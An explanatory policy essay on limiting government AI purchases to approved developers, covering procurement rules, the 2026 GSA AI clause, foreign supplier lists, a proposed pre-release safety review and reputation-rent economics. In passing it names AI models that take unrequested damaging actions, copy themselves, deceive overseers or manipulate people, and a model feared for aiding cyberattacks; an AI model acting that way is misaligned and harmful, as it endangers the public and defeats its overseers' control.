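# Restricting government AI procurement to approved developers and its effect on safety

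## What does it mean to buy AI only from approved developers?

Restricting AI procurement to approved developers means that public bodies may buy AI only from companies that a government has already examined for safety and accepted. Companies that pass go on an approved list, and only those companies can sell to the state. The policy is aimed mainly at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but it also affects the many smaller firms that build products on those models.

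### How public bodies buy

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and building works by public bodies such as ministries, armed forces, cities, hospitals and schools. In 2023 it made up 12.7% of GDP across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, or about 30% of government spending, according to the OECD's *Size of public procurement*. Regional and local bodies did 62.5% of the buying. A list of approved developers that binds only national ministries would therefore not cover most public purchasing, although that figure is for all purchases and the share for AI may differ. US federal agencies already buy AI to analyse weather hazards, speed up benefits claims and sort feedback from veterans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition*.

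A typical purchase begins with a solicitation, in which the public body describes what it needs and invites firms to submit offers, or bids. Part 2 of the *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the main rulebook for US federal buying), defines an offer as a response that would bind the firm to perform the contract if the government accepted it. Officials compare the bids on price or on "best value", which means the greatest overall benefit in the government's estimation, and sign a contract with the winner.

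The World Trade Organization's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (2012), a treaty that binds those members that have joined it, distinguishes three ways of deciding who may bid. In open tendering, any interested supplier may bid. In selective tendering, the buyer invites only suppliers it has recognised as qualified. In limited tendering, the buyer contacts the supplier or suppliers of its choice. Closed procurement, meaning public buying in which only firms approved beforehand may compete, resembles selective tendering but is stricter.

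Open competition also limits who can sell to the government. In the United States, "full and open competition" means that all *responsible* sources may compete. Under Part 9 of the *FAR Overhaul*, a firm has to show that it has the money, skills, equipment and record of integrity to do the job, though officials may not turn it down merely because it has no track record. (Agencies can apply the new text before it formally enters the regulation. The Department of Energy, in *PF 2025-58 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 9* (2025), told its contracting offices to follow it from 3 November 2025.) Every government has eligibility rules like these. An approved list adds a demanding new one and moves the check to before any particular purchase begins.

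### Five ways to narrow the field

Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about claims, and four firms want to supply it. Alder and Birch are frontier developers that sell chatbots running on their own models. Cedar is a young company with its own small model. Dogwood doesn't train models but sells a well-made interface that runs on Birch's. The agency could consider safety in the purchase in five ways, each of which leaves a different set of firms able to compete.

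The government can put **safety terms in every contract** and let all four firms bid if they accept them. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) is the federal government's main civilian purchasing agency. Its standard clause for large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, took effect on 19 October 2026. Contractors must report security incidents within 72 hours and give the government a way to oversee the system and intervene, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The government may also run its own automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

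Terms like these exclude nobody by name, but they burden some bidders more than others. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the contractor stays responsible even when the model belongs to a third party, so Dogwood would have to answer for a model it does not control. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman argued that an earlier draft would fall hardest on small and mid-sized AI companies, while large incumbents could absorb the terms or negotiate around them. GSA has since softened the clause, which now passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This probably helps Dogwood very little, because every question from a claimant goes through Birch's model.

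**The agency can give extra points for safety.** All four may still bid, but safety counts toward their scores. The WTO agreement leaves room for this: buyers may consider quality, technical merit and environmental characteristics as well as price, and the list of criteria is open-ended. Suppose the agency awards up to 50 points for price, 30 for the quality of answers and 20 for safety. Alder is expensive and careful, and scores 35, 27 and 18, a total of 80. Cedar is cheap and has done little safety work, and scores 50, 22 and 6, a total of 78. Alder wins, but would have lost by ten points without the safety scores. If Cedar's answers had been slightly better, worth 25 points instead of 22, Cedar would have won with 81 despite its poor safety score. Under a points system, a firm can make up for poor safety with a lower price or better answers. To prevent this, the agency has to set a minimum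 safety score, which is itself an eligibility rule.

**Exclusion of named firms.** Here the government issues an exclusion order, an official decision that bars a named supplier. If the order names Birch, then Alder, Cedar and any other firm it doesn't name may still bid. Whether Dogwood can sell to the government depends on the order's wording, because the federal definition of "ineligible" can cover subcontracting as well as contracting, and Dogwood has nothing to sell without Birch's model. The WTO agreement allows a government to exclude a supplier where it has supporting evidence, so a firm stays eligible unless the government has a case against it.

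**A list of approved products.** A list reverses the presumption, so a product is excluded until it has passed. The *qualified products list*, long familiar to federal buyers, contains products that have met all the stated requirements in examination and testing. Getting a product or firm onto such a list is called qualification, and it generally happens before any particular purchase. Suppose testers have passed Alder's current model and Birch's model from last year. Alder may bid. Birch may bid with the old model but not with its newer and perhaps safer one. Dogwood may bid if its chatbot runs on the listed Birch model, unless the list covers finished chatbots, in which case Dogwood needs a test of its own. Cedar has to wait for its product to be tested and passed before it can bid.

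**A list of approved developers** is the strictest of the five. The *FAR Overhaul* includes something similar, the *qualified manufacturers list*, but a manufacturer gets onto that list through tests of a specific product. A list of safe AI developers would instead judge how a company trains, tests, guards and releases its models. Suppose that Alder passes and that Birch fails because it reports accidents late. Alder is now the only one of the four that may bid. Birch's older model is excluded even though it passed its own test, and Dogwood is excluded too unless it rebuilds its chatbot on Alder's model. Cedar, which has twelve employees, is excluded because it has not finished the application. Its model may be too weak to do anyone serious harm, but the list approves firms, not individual models.

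Existing law would soften the last two arrangements. A US agency that wants a qualification requirement must justify it in writing, estimate what testing will cost applicants, choose the least restrictive requirement that serves the purpose, and keep the list open to newcomers. An unlisted firm may still bid if it can prove before the award date that it meets the standard, but the contracting officer need not delay the award while it does so. If qualification takes six months and the bidding period lasts six weeks, Cedar could not qualify in time. Fully closed procurement, which gives unlisted firms no such chance, would go further than these rules ordinarily allow.

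The WTO's procurement agreement limits the conditions for taking part to those essential to ensure that a supplier has the legal, financial, commercial and technical capacity for the purchase. A condition about a developer's conduct with models that the agency will never use is hard to justify on those grounds. A government might instead rely on the agreement's exception for procurement indispensable to national security, which is easier to argue for a defence ministry than for a benefits office.

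### Approving a model or approving its developer

Examiners assess the product itself for a product list and the company that makes it for a developer list, and choosing between the two is harder for AI than for most goods. Under Part 9, an agency must re-examine a listed product when the maker has changed it enough to put the earlier result in doubt. The wording refers to materials, processing and plants, which suits hardware that stays the same for years. Agencies need to review the requirements behind a list only every seven years.

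Developers change their models every few weeks. If a new version arrives every six weeks and a thorough evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves) takes eight, the approved version is always out of date. The agency can stay on the old version and go without fixes, including security fixes. Or it can accept untested updates, which make the approval less meaningful each time. It could order new tests only after large changes, but then somebody has to decide what counts as large, and small changes can also have unintended effects. The GSA clause requires contractors to notify the agency of model changes, but the agency still won't know from the notice whether the old test result holds.

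It is also unclear what "the model" includes. Tillipman describes the guardrails around a commercial system as a stack, in which some refusals come from the model's training and others from standing instructions or from controls the company has placed around the model. A company can change those controls without changing the model. Approval of a model therefore has to specify a configuration, including the instructions and filters, or it won't cover the system that claimants talk to.

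A developer's practices last longer than any one model. They include the tests a model must pass before release, who inside the company can stop a launch, how the company protects its models from theft and how it handles accidents. Approval based on these practices could stand for a year or more and cover each new model as it appears. But it is hard to verify that a company follows them. An evaluator can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight, while examining a company takes an audit, an outside inspection of its systems, records and practices, and the auditors depend on the access the company grants. The most telling evidence is whether managers delay a profitable release after a bad test result, and that evidence is rare.

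Approving developers and approving individual models lead to different mistakes. A developer list would let through a bad model from a careful developer and keep out a harmless one from a careless developer. Removing a developer also has wider effects than removing a model. When one model is removed, an agency loses an upgrade, but when a developer is removed, the agency can lose every tool it has bought from that company, so officials will hesitate longer before doing it. A government could require both a sound developer and a tested model, though this would mean waiting for two approvals.

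### Three things a buyer can mean by "safe"

So far the word "safe" has stood for whatever the examiners test. Buyers use it for at least three different things.

One is the secure handling of government data. Claimants will type their illnesses, debts and addresses into the benefits agency's chatbot, and the agency must keep outsiders from reading or altering them. Most of the GSA clause is about this. According to MeriTalk, contractors must generally keep government data at agreed premises or with government-vetted cloud services, separate it from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends, and leave it out of model training unless the contract permits it.

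Another is reliable service. The chatbot should be running on Monday morning and give the right deadline for an appeal. The GSA clause also covers this by requiring "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and acknowledgment of uncertainty where good information is lacking.

The remaining meaning is that the model does not cause serious harm, whether by helping someone build a weapon or break into a power company's network, or by taking damaging actions that nobody asked for. A developer's safety performance is how well it prevents such harm, judged by tests, audits and incidents rather than by its promises. The victims of this harm may have no connection with the purchase. An agency hears from its own claimants if the chatbot leaks records or misstates a deadline, but it may never learn that the same underlying model helped a criminal in another country while the agency's own service worked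 perfectly. An ordinary buyer thus has good reasons of its own to insist on data security and reliability, but much weaker reasons to pay for preventing harm to strangers.

A list can serve any one of these aims and ignore the others. For example, a model on a well-guarded server can still explain to a user how to attack a hospital's computers. The aims can also conflict. The March 2026 draft of the GSA clause strictly protected government data, but it also forbade AI systems to refuse requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Tillipman pointed out that vendors often block medical or legal questions because they do not trust the model to answer them correctly, and that some of their limits are safety engineering. A product could have met all the draft's data rules and become less safe in both other senses by complying with its rule on refusals.

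A clause that provides for safety tests can also provide for tests with other purposes. The final GSA clause keeps the government's right to assess models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's article *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she did not know exactly what that last phrase meant and worried that it could become a reason to refuse to work with a company over its content. The clause governs contracts and does not create an approved list, but an eligibility rule with the same wording would determine which companies could bid.

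Supporters of approved lists expect developers to compete on safety to win and keep a place. Critics expect the lists to protect the firms already on them from new competitors, or to serve purposes that have little to do with safety.

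## Who may sell AI to governments today, and does safety decide it?

In the United States, a developer does not have to pass a safety test before selling AI to civilian agencies. Federal buyers check whether a company is financially sound, whether its prices are fair and whether it will protect government data. Under a 2025 executive order, they must also consider whether its language models are politically neutral. They address safety, in the sense of preventing serious harm, mostly after the sale, through the terms of the contract. Several other governments keep lists of accepted technology suppliers, but they too choose suppliers mostly on criteria other than safety.

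### The American channels

Companies sell to civilian agencies mainly through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of long-term contracts with thousands of companies. To join, a company sends GSA an offer with evidence about its finances, past work and prices. Once GSA and the company have negotiated and signed a contract, agencies can order from the company without drawing up a new one each time. GSA added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the schedule in August 2025. This made their models easier to buy, but a developer without a schedule contract can still sell through a reseller that has one, or directly to an agency that runs its own purchase.

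GSA also negotiates for the whole government through a programme called OneGov. Its AI deals cost agencies as little as $0.47 to $1 each, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the technology, whether or not they use it. OpenAI says it has over 1 million users across federal, state and local government.

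At $1 each, 120 orders would bring in $120. GSA says its temporary AI offers have saved the government $1.4 billion, which gives a rough idea of what the same tools would cost at normal prices, although agencies would surely have bought fewer of them. A developer that lost its OneGov deal during this period would have lost almost no revenue, but mainly the chance to get a very large workforce used to its product before the price went up.

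Smeltzer expects the price to rise "eventually". A month before three of the most popular deals were due to expire, she said some makers had agreed to extend their offers and others were preparing new ones. Some agencies had already used the OneGov prices as a starting point for their own contracts outside GSA.

GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business in October 2026, more than a year after the programme's first big AI deals, Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*. The company, (US)AI of Maryland, offers discounts on software licences and pilots until 30 September 2028. It has no connection with USAi, GSA's platform where agency staff can try several companies' models before their agency buys.

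None of these channels requires a developer to show how it prevents serious harm. Cloud services generally have to pass FedRAMP, the federal security review, but that review checks how well a service protects data. The only government-wide condition on what a model tells its users concerns politics. The 2025 order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", as FedScoop noted. This is effectively an eligibility rule, and a careless developer could satisfy it. The government-wide ban on Anthropic in early 2026 grew out of a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use the company's models, not out of a failed safety test.

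### GSA's AI clause from March to October

GSA's contract clause for language models is the closest thing to a common standard for companies that sell AI to civilian agencies. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) dates the first version to January 2026, but the version that caused the dispute reached the industry on 6 March. GSA at first allowed two weeks for comments, then extended the deadline to 3 April after companies complained. Jennifer Aubel, a consultant with nearly 20 years of GSA work, told FedScoop (*GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*) that she had never seen a change of this size introduced in this way.

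GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The same part of the draft would have banned refusals based on a vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that companies would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. The ban therefore targeted the filters and usage rules around a model, and apparently allowed refusals that came from the model's training.

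The draft also took precedence over any conflicting commercial terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* described the combined effect as overriding vendors' safety policies. The licence used nearly the same words as the Pentagon's "all lawful use" policy, which Anthropic had refused because it would have removed the company's restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. To sell through GSA, a developer with strict rules about use would have had to give up some of them, unlike a developer with no such rules.

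The March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that the AI system was truthful and a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The draft would have made a contractor liable for the reasonable cost of removing the system if an agency ended the contract because the contractor had failed to comply with these principles. It attached no such liability to weakened safeguards.

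A paragraph at the end of the draft let an agency and a contractor agree to change some of the terms for a particular order. They could renegotiate the licence, the ban on refusals and the duty to report weakened safeguards, which was one of the main safety requirements. They could not renegotiate the government's right to test or the political requirements in the unbiased AI principles.

Smaller firms worried more about being held responsible for someone else's model. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and rents the underlying model under a standard online agreement it cannot negotiate. GSA also proposed banning any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled.

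GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. It dropped the flat ban on foreign components and asked contractors to "maximize" their use of models from US-incorporated companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft covered only language models that process government data and limited the government's licence to the scope of the contract, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). It kept the unbiased AI principles.

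More than 75 comments followed, many of them hostile. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which sells data platforms to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform company responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia, the chip maker, objected that the draft would exclude open models, which anyone can download and run, from federal contracts regardless of their quality. It argued that the publisher of an open model may have no relationship with the government and never see its data, so the publisher could not take on the duties that the draft passed down to it.

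GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a deviation from its regulations, which allowed it to take effect on 19 October, before formal rulemaking. The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of it. Nvidia got part of what it wanted, because contractors need not pass the rules on foreign control down to the makers of "fully open" models, who publish the code and training data as well as the weights. A model with only its weights published is not exempt, according to FedScoop.

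The final rule replaces the long political passage with a single duty to make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles if the government asks, and the executive order behind those principles still binds the agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that an official could still use the accuracy wording to "force the hand of a vendor", but he thought the shorter version left less room for political misuse.

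### What the clause does for safety

A few provisions of the final clause could reveal or limit a dangerous model. Under the most direct one, a contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that materially reduces a model's guardrails, increases its bias or makes it less truthful. By contrast, Legal 500 reports that adding or replacing a model requires written notice 30 days in advance.

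Suppose Birch, the developer from the earlier example, loosens the filter that stops its model from writing malicious software. Dogwood, whose benefits chatbot runs on Birch's model, would have to report the change within the week. But Dogwood can report only what Birch tells it, and someone at one of the two companies has to decide that the change was "material". Meanwhile the agency keeps using the model with the weaker filter. If Dogwood instead switched from Birch's model to Alder's, the agency would get a month's warning, even if Alder's model was safer.

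The right to test is broader, because the government decides what its tests cover. But the government does not have to run any tests, and the clause sets no score that a model must reach. Under the March draft, the tests applied to the system "as deployed and configured for government users". That is sensible for an agency that wants to know how its own chatbot behaves, but less useful for protecting the public, because a criminal would use the developer's public product, which may have different filters.

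The March draft also let GSA keep its test questions and methods secret. This would make good results more believable, because developers could not train a model specifically to pass the test. But a company that failed might not learn why, and would find it hard to show that a test of "ideological content" had been unfair.

Between June and September, GSA strengthened its power to suspend a model. The June draft let the government suspend use "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". Now it can do so at any time, and FedScoop mentions no condition in its account of the new wording. An agency could therefore suspend a model within hours of a frightening report, without first proving a fault, or for reasons unrelated to performance.

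The incident rules are narrower. The 72-hour reporting duty covers only incidents that affect the model used for the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The June draft covered any incident affecting companies that handle government data. If Birch's model helped someone attack a hospital, the incident rule would not require a report unless government data was also at risk. Yet that attack would matter far more than most data leaks to a government judging Birch's safety performance.

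The duty to let agencies oversee the model includes letting them trace what it has done. According to MeriTalk, when a model works through a task in several steps, the system must summarize the steps it records, but it doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning. This should help an agency find out why an AI system changed a claimant's record or sent a file to the wrong place.

Contractors must disclose whether anyone has modified the model to meet a foreign government's requirements, and this rule could affect safety. A developer that changed its model to comply with the European Union's AI rules would presumably have to disclose the change, even if it made the model safer. The rule requires only disclosure, but it puts foreign safety rules in the same category as foreign interference.

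An agency can end the contract of a contractor that breaks the clause, and the contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours of learning of it. GSA has capped the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the order's value, which is at most $500,000 on a $2 million order and 25 cents on an order at the promotional price of $1.

A company could lose more by refusing the clause than by breaking it. GSA plans to add the clause to the schedule in an update set for 6 November 2026, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), written when the clause was still a draft, explains that companies already on the schedule get 60 days to accept such a change and that GSA can decline to renew the contracts of those that don't. A company that refuses would risk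 its whole schedule contract, including products that have nothing to do with AI. For firms that depend on the schedule, accepting the clause is therefore close to an eligibility rule, but they qualify by signing, and GSA does not first test whether they can comply.

### Supplier lists in other countries

Canada comes closest to having a list of approved AI companies. In 2019 its federal government opened a list of 73 pre-qualified AI suppliers. Applicants had to show experience delivering AI work and some competence in AI ethics. A consultancy that has never trained a model can meet these requirements, because they concern a supplier's staff and methods. The list was not designed to compare how well frontier developers prevent serious harm.

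Britain chose a more open arrangement. In 2020 the Crown Commercial Service, then the central buying agency, set up a purchasing system for AI. Suppliers that met its entry conditions could join at any time instead of waiting years for the list to reopen. Public bodies then ran competitions among the members, who were not guaranteed any work.

Japan's ISMAP programme is stricter, and it approves products. An outside auditor checks a cloud service against a set of security controls, and ministries are in principle supposed to choose registered services. An AI model sold to a ministry as a cloud service therefore faces a real barrier, but the auditors assess the security of the service, not the model's answers to users.

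China has used approved lists to replace foreign suppliers. In December 2023 a state testing centre published lists of "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems for government computers. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that the 18 approved processors included chips from Huawei and Phytium but none from the American companies Intel and AMD. The lists cover the hardware and software that AI systems run on, not AI developers. "Safe" here largely meant that the technology did not depend on foreign suppliers, which is a very different standard from whether a product causes harm.

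### Proposals to make safety a condition of sale

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made the clearest American proposal in a letter to President Trump on 11 May 2026. It asked him to make federal contracts conditional on a safety evaluation before a model's release. The group was responding to reports that the White House planned to screen frontier models, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about AI-assisted cyberattacks.

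The scheme would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the previous 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Affiliated companies would count together, so a developer could not avoid the scheme by splitting up. The group preferred a threshold based on the developer because a model's abilities now depend partly on the tools and computing power around it, and a threshold based on the model alone may soon be out of date. According to Godoy's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, California uses a similar threshold for the safety reporting rules it enacted in 2025.

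In the example, Alder and Birch would probably have to pass a review, while Cedar, which has twelve employees, could keep selling without one. Unlike a closed list, the scheme spares small companies the cost of an evaluation, but it rests on the assumption that only companies that spend heavily can build dangerous models. If the cost of training a model with a given set of abilities halved every year, a developer could match a $160 million model for $40 million two years later, and could fall below the spending threshold.

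The reviewers would first check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested they might add other dangers later, such as models that copy themselves, deceive their overseers or manipulate people. This review would come much closer to measuring safety performance than anything in the GSA clause, although it would still measure what a model can do more than how its developer behaves.

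The judging would involve the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI would help develop the methods and would have at least an advisory role until Congress created a permanent agency. However, its test results are not linked to purchasing. GSA's March draft, for example, did not mention them.

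Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a developer would have to complete the evaluation and receive a "greenlight for release" to hold federal contracts. The proposal does not specify whether a developer whose new model failed would also lose its contracts for older models that had passed, or what would happen to a firm like Dogwood that builds on someone else's model. If Birch lost only the right to sell its newest model, it could keep selling the old one to government customers while it fixed the problem. If it lost every contract, it would have a much stronger reason to be careful, and agencies would have a much stronger reason to ask for an exception.

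The threat of losing contracts would also affect some developers more than others. The government could withhold contracts without waiting for Congress, but a developer with few government customers would have little to lose. The group therefore wanted a new enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose fines for non-compliance. It also asked for incident reporting whether or not a model had been released, because unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was still restricting it.

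The letter included protections against political misuse. Reviewers from a government body would have to step aside if that body was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review. The government would publish its methods and findings, apart from trade secrets and dangerous details. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could inspect the process. The group also urged Congress to write the scheme into law, because the next president could easily reverse an executive order.

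The White House has since moved toward reviewing some models. In August 2026 officials said the government would for now examine only closed models for security risks, as Will reported. If contracts depended on such a review, a developer that published its model's weights could sell without one, while a rival with an equally capable closed model would need approval first.

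## How could a short list make developers safer?

Supporters of approved lists argue that a place on a short list is worth money, so a developer will spend on safety to keep it. The argument draws on economic research on goods whose quality a buyer can neither check beforehand nor enforce in court. The argument holds only if the place brings in enough profit and a careless developer stands a real chance of losing it.

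### Why a buyer might pay more than it has to

Much of what makes a developer safe is hard to write into a contract. The benefits agency from the earlier example can require Birch to run a certain test before each release and check whether Birch ran it. But it can't easily require Birch's engineers to search hard for dangers that the test misses, or its managers to postpone a launch when a result worries them. If the agency suspected that Birch had cut corners, it would struggle to prove this to a judge.

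Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained how buyers can get this kind of quality anyway. They assumed that no court enforces promises and that sellers care only about money. In their model, buyers can't tell a good product from a bad one until they have bought it, but when a seller cheats one customer, all the others hear about it and stop buying.

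Even the threat of losing customers doesn't deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. An honest seller then makes no profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It can make a quick profit by selling one batch of bad goods at the price of good ones. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for anything better than the lowest quality they can verify. Good products disappear from the market even though people would have paid for them.

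A higher price gives the seller a rent, meaning profit above what it needs to stay in business, that lasts only as long as customers trust it. The seller will stay honest if those future rents are worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler likened the extra payment to "protection money". They traced the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious metals.

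Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also concluded that good products have to sell for more than they cost, or sellers will cut quality before buyers notice. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), gives a formula for the extra payment. In the simplest case, it equals what the seller would save by cheating, multiplied by the interest rate. Suppose a product costs $100 to make well and $60 to make badly, and the interest rate is 10% over the time buyers take to notice. The extra payment is then 10% of the $40 saving, so the price has to be $104.

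An extra four dollars is a small amount to pay to keep a seller honest, but the amount grows when cheating is hard to detect. If buyers notice cheating only one time in ten, the extra payment has to be ten times as large, and the price rises to $140. Shapiro gave safety features as an example of something buyers may be unable to judge even after the purchase. This is a serious problem for AI, because an agency may never hear about the harm a model does to people outside it.

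An enforceable minimum standard reduces the extra payment needed to deter cheating. If the law forbids the $60 version and the worst legal product costs $80 to make, a cheating seller saves $20 instead of $40, and the extra payment halves. So a government that wants safe AI should put every requirement it can specify and check into the contract, and rely on extra payments only for the rest.

High prices attract new sellers, but in Klein and Leffler's account the price doesn't fall, because buyers distrust anyone who charges less. Newcomers instead compete by spending on things that lose their value if the firm is caught cheating, such as an expensive sign with its name on it. The extra profit from the high price then becomes an ordinary return on that spending, which serves as collateral. An AI developer that builds a secure facility usable only for government work puts up the same kind of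 collateral. Such spending can give a seller something to lose even without a short list.

The arrangement works only if the seller expects future sales. If everyone knows when the last sale will take place, the seller will cheat on it, having no later business to lose. Buyers who foresee this won't pay extra on that sale, so the seller has no reason to be honest on the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. Klein and Leffler found that trust can survive if the end date is uncertain. A list with a fixed expiry date would therefore give developers less reason to be safe than one that might end at some unknown date.

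### Why the number of sellers matters

A government could pay high prices to everyone, but it usually wants bidders to compete. *Relational Contracts and Competitive Screening* (Calzolari and Spagnolo, 2009) studies the conflict between paying high prices and making bidders compete. In its model, a buyer repeatedly needs the same job done. Suppliers' costs vary from one contract to the next, and only the suppliers know them, so the buyer holds an auction to find the cheapest. The buyer can see how good the work is but can't prove it in court.

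Each additional bidder lowers the price the buyer expects to pay. It also reduces what each supplier can expect to earn from future contracts, because each one wins less often and earns a thinner margin when it wins. If costs are spread evenly over some range, going from three bidders to six cuts each firm's expected profit by about 71%, compared with 50% if twice as many firms simply shared the same total profit.

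If a buyer cares enough about quality that no court can enforce, it does better to invite only a small, stable group of suppliers and threaten to replace any that perform badly. The more such quality matters, the smaller the group should be. Calzolari and Spagnolo pointed to Toyota, which kept a few trusted suppliers, looked after their profits, gave the best ones larger orders and replaced those that performed badly. General Motors relied more on open competition.

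The procurement scholar Steven Kelman observed that private firms hold open auctions less often than governments, leave suppliers higher margins and are happier with what they buy. Firms and governments are very different organisations, so these comparisons can't show that restricted competition caused the better results. But they do suggest that experienced buyers spending their own money don't always want as many bidders as possible.

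A buyer could instead keep the competition open and promise a bonus for good work. In the model, this is the best arrangement when there are few suppliers, because the buyer can't easily replace one it has cheated out of a bonus. When many firms are waiting outside, suppliers have little reason to believe the promise. Public bodies often can't pay discretionary bonuses because they have to account for their spending. For such buyers, Calzolari and Spagnolo concluded that a restricted pool with a threat of exclusion is the best choice in almost all cases. This is probably the best theoretical support for approved lists, since it starts from constraints that governments actually face.

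*Relational Contracts and the Value of Loyalty* (Board, 2011) derives a similar division between "insiders", with whom the buyer trades freely, and "outsiders", whom it disfavours. Suppliers can exploit a buyer once it depends on them, so the buyer has to let them earn rents to keep them honest. Each new supplier must earn rents too, so adding one is costly even if it would sometimes do the job more cheaply.

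When quality is crucial, the best policy in Calzolari and Spagnolo's model may be to keep renewing a contract with a single supplier, which amounts to a list of one. But the buyer in the model can replace that supplier with an equally good outsider at no cost. A ministry that has trained its staff on one developer's tools and connected those tools to its records can't do that. For AI, a short list therefore needs capable firms outside it that could take over.

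With fewer bidders, a government is also less likely to find a low price, and firms that repeatedly face the same rivals can collude more easily. Calzolari and Spagnolo found that collusion sometimes helps the buyer, because higher profits give firms more to lose by being careless, but a government would find this hard to explain to taxpayers.

### How much safety would a place on the list buy?

A small calculation shows how profit and the risk of removal work together. Suppose a developer earns π a year from being on the list, before spending c a year on safety. If it lets safety lapse for a year, the government removes it with probability q. Money received next year is worth a fraction δ of the same amount today.

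A developer that always stays safe earns π − c every year. Today, that whole stream of profits is worth

V = (π − c) / (1 − δ).

A one-year lapse saves c. But it brings a probability q of losing the future stream, which starts next year and is therefore worth δV today. So the developer stays safe if

c ≤ δqV.

Replacing V with its value and solving for c gives

**c ≤ δqπ / (1 − δ + δq).**

The right-hand side is the most that the developer would willingly spend on safety each year to protect its place. (Rearranged, the condition matches Shapiro's formula for hard-to-detect cheating, with q as the chance that buyers notice.)

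If a developer earns $100 million a year before safety costs and δ is 0.9, it will spend up to about $82 million a year on safety when a lapse leads to removal half the time (q = 0.5), and up to about $47 million when a lapse leads to removal one time in ten (q = 0.1). All the numbers in this calculation are only illustrative. With q at 0.1 and safety costing $40 million a year, the future stream of profit is worth $600 million. The expected loss from a lapse is then $54 million in today's money, which is more than the $40 million the developer would save by cutting corners. If safety costs $50 million, the stream is worth $500 million and the expected loss is only $45 million, so the developer cuts corners.

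The probability q is the chance that examiners catch a lapse multiplied by the chance that officials then remove the firm. If examiners catch half of all lapses and officials remove the firm in one out of five of those cases, q is only 0.1. Doubling the profit always doubles the amount the developer will spend, but raising q helps most when it is low. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 increases spending from $47 million to about $81 million, while raising it from 0.5 to 1, where removal is certain, adds only about $8 million more.

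Suppose listed firms equally share a total of $300 million a year from being on the list. A longer list gives each firm a smaller share, but it also makes it easier to remove a firm, because agencies can turn to the others.

| Firms on the list | Profit per firm | Chance that a lapse leads to removal | Most that each firm would spend on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 million | 0 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 million | 0.1 | $47 million |
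| 6 | $50 million | 0.5 | $41 million |
| 10 | $30 million | 0.5 | $25 million |

The single firm has the most to lose but no reason to spend anything, because the government can't do without it. Among the other lists, the best choice depends on what adequate safety costs. If it costs $40 million a year, a list of three or six would work, but a list of ten would fail. At $45 million, only the list of three would work. Three firms with a q of 0.5 would each spend up to $82 million, so supporters should want a short list from which the government actually removes firms, though it's unclear whether it would remove one it depends on.

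The calculation assumes that:

- firms are identical, care only about money and know the value of q;
- profits and safety costs stay the same every year, and the total profit doesn't shrink as the list grows;
- removal is permanent, and a lapse has no other cost, such as a fine, a lawsuit or lost private customers;
- the government never removes a careful firm by mistake.

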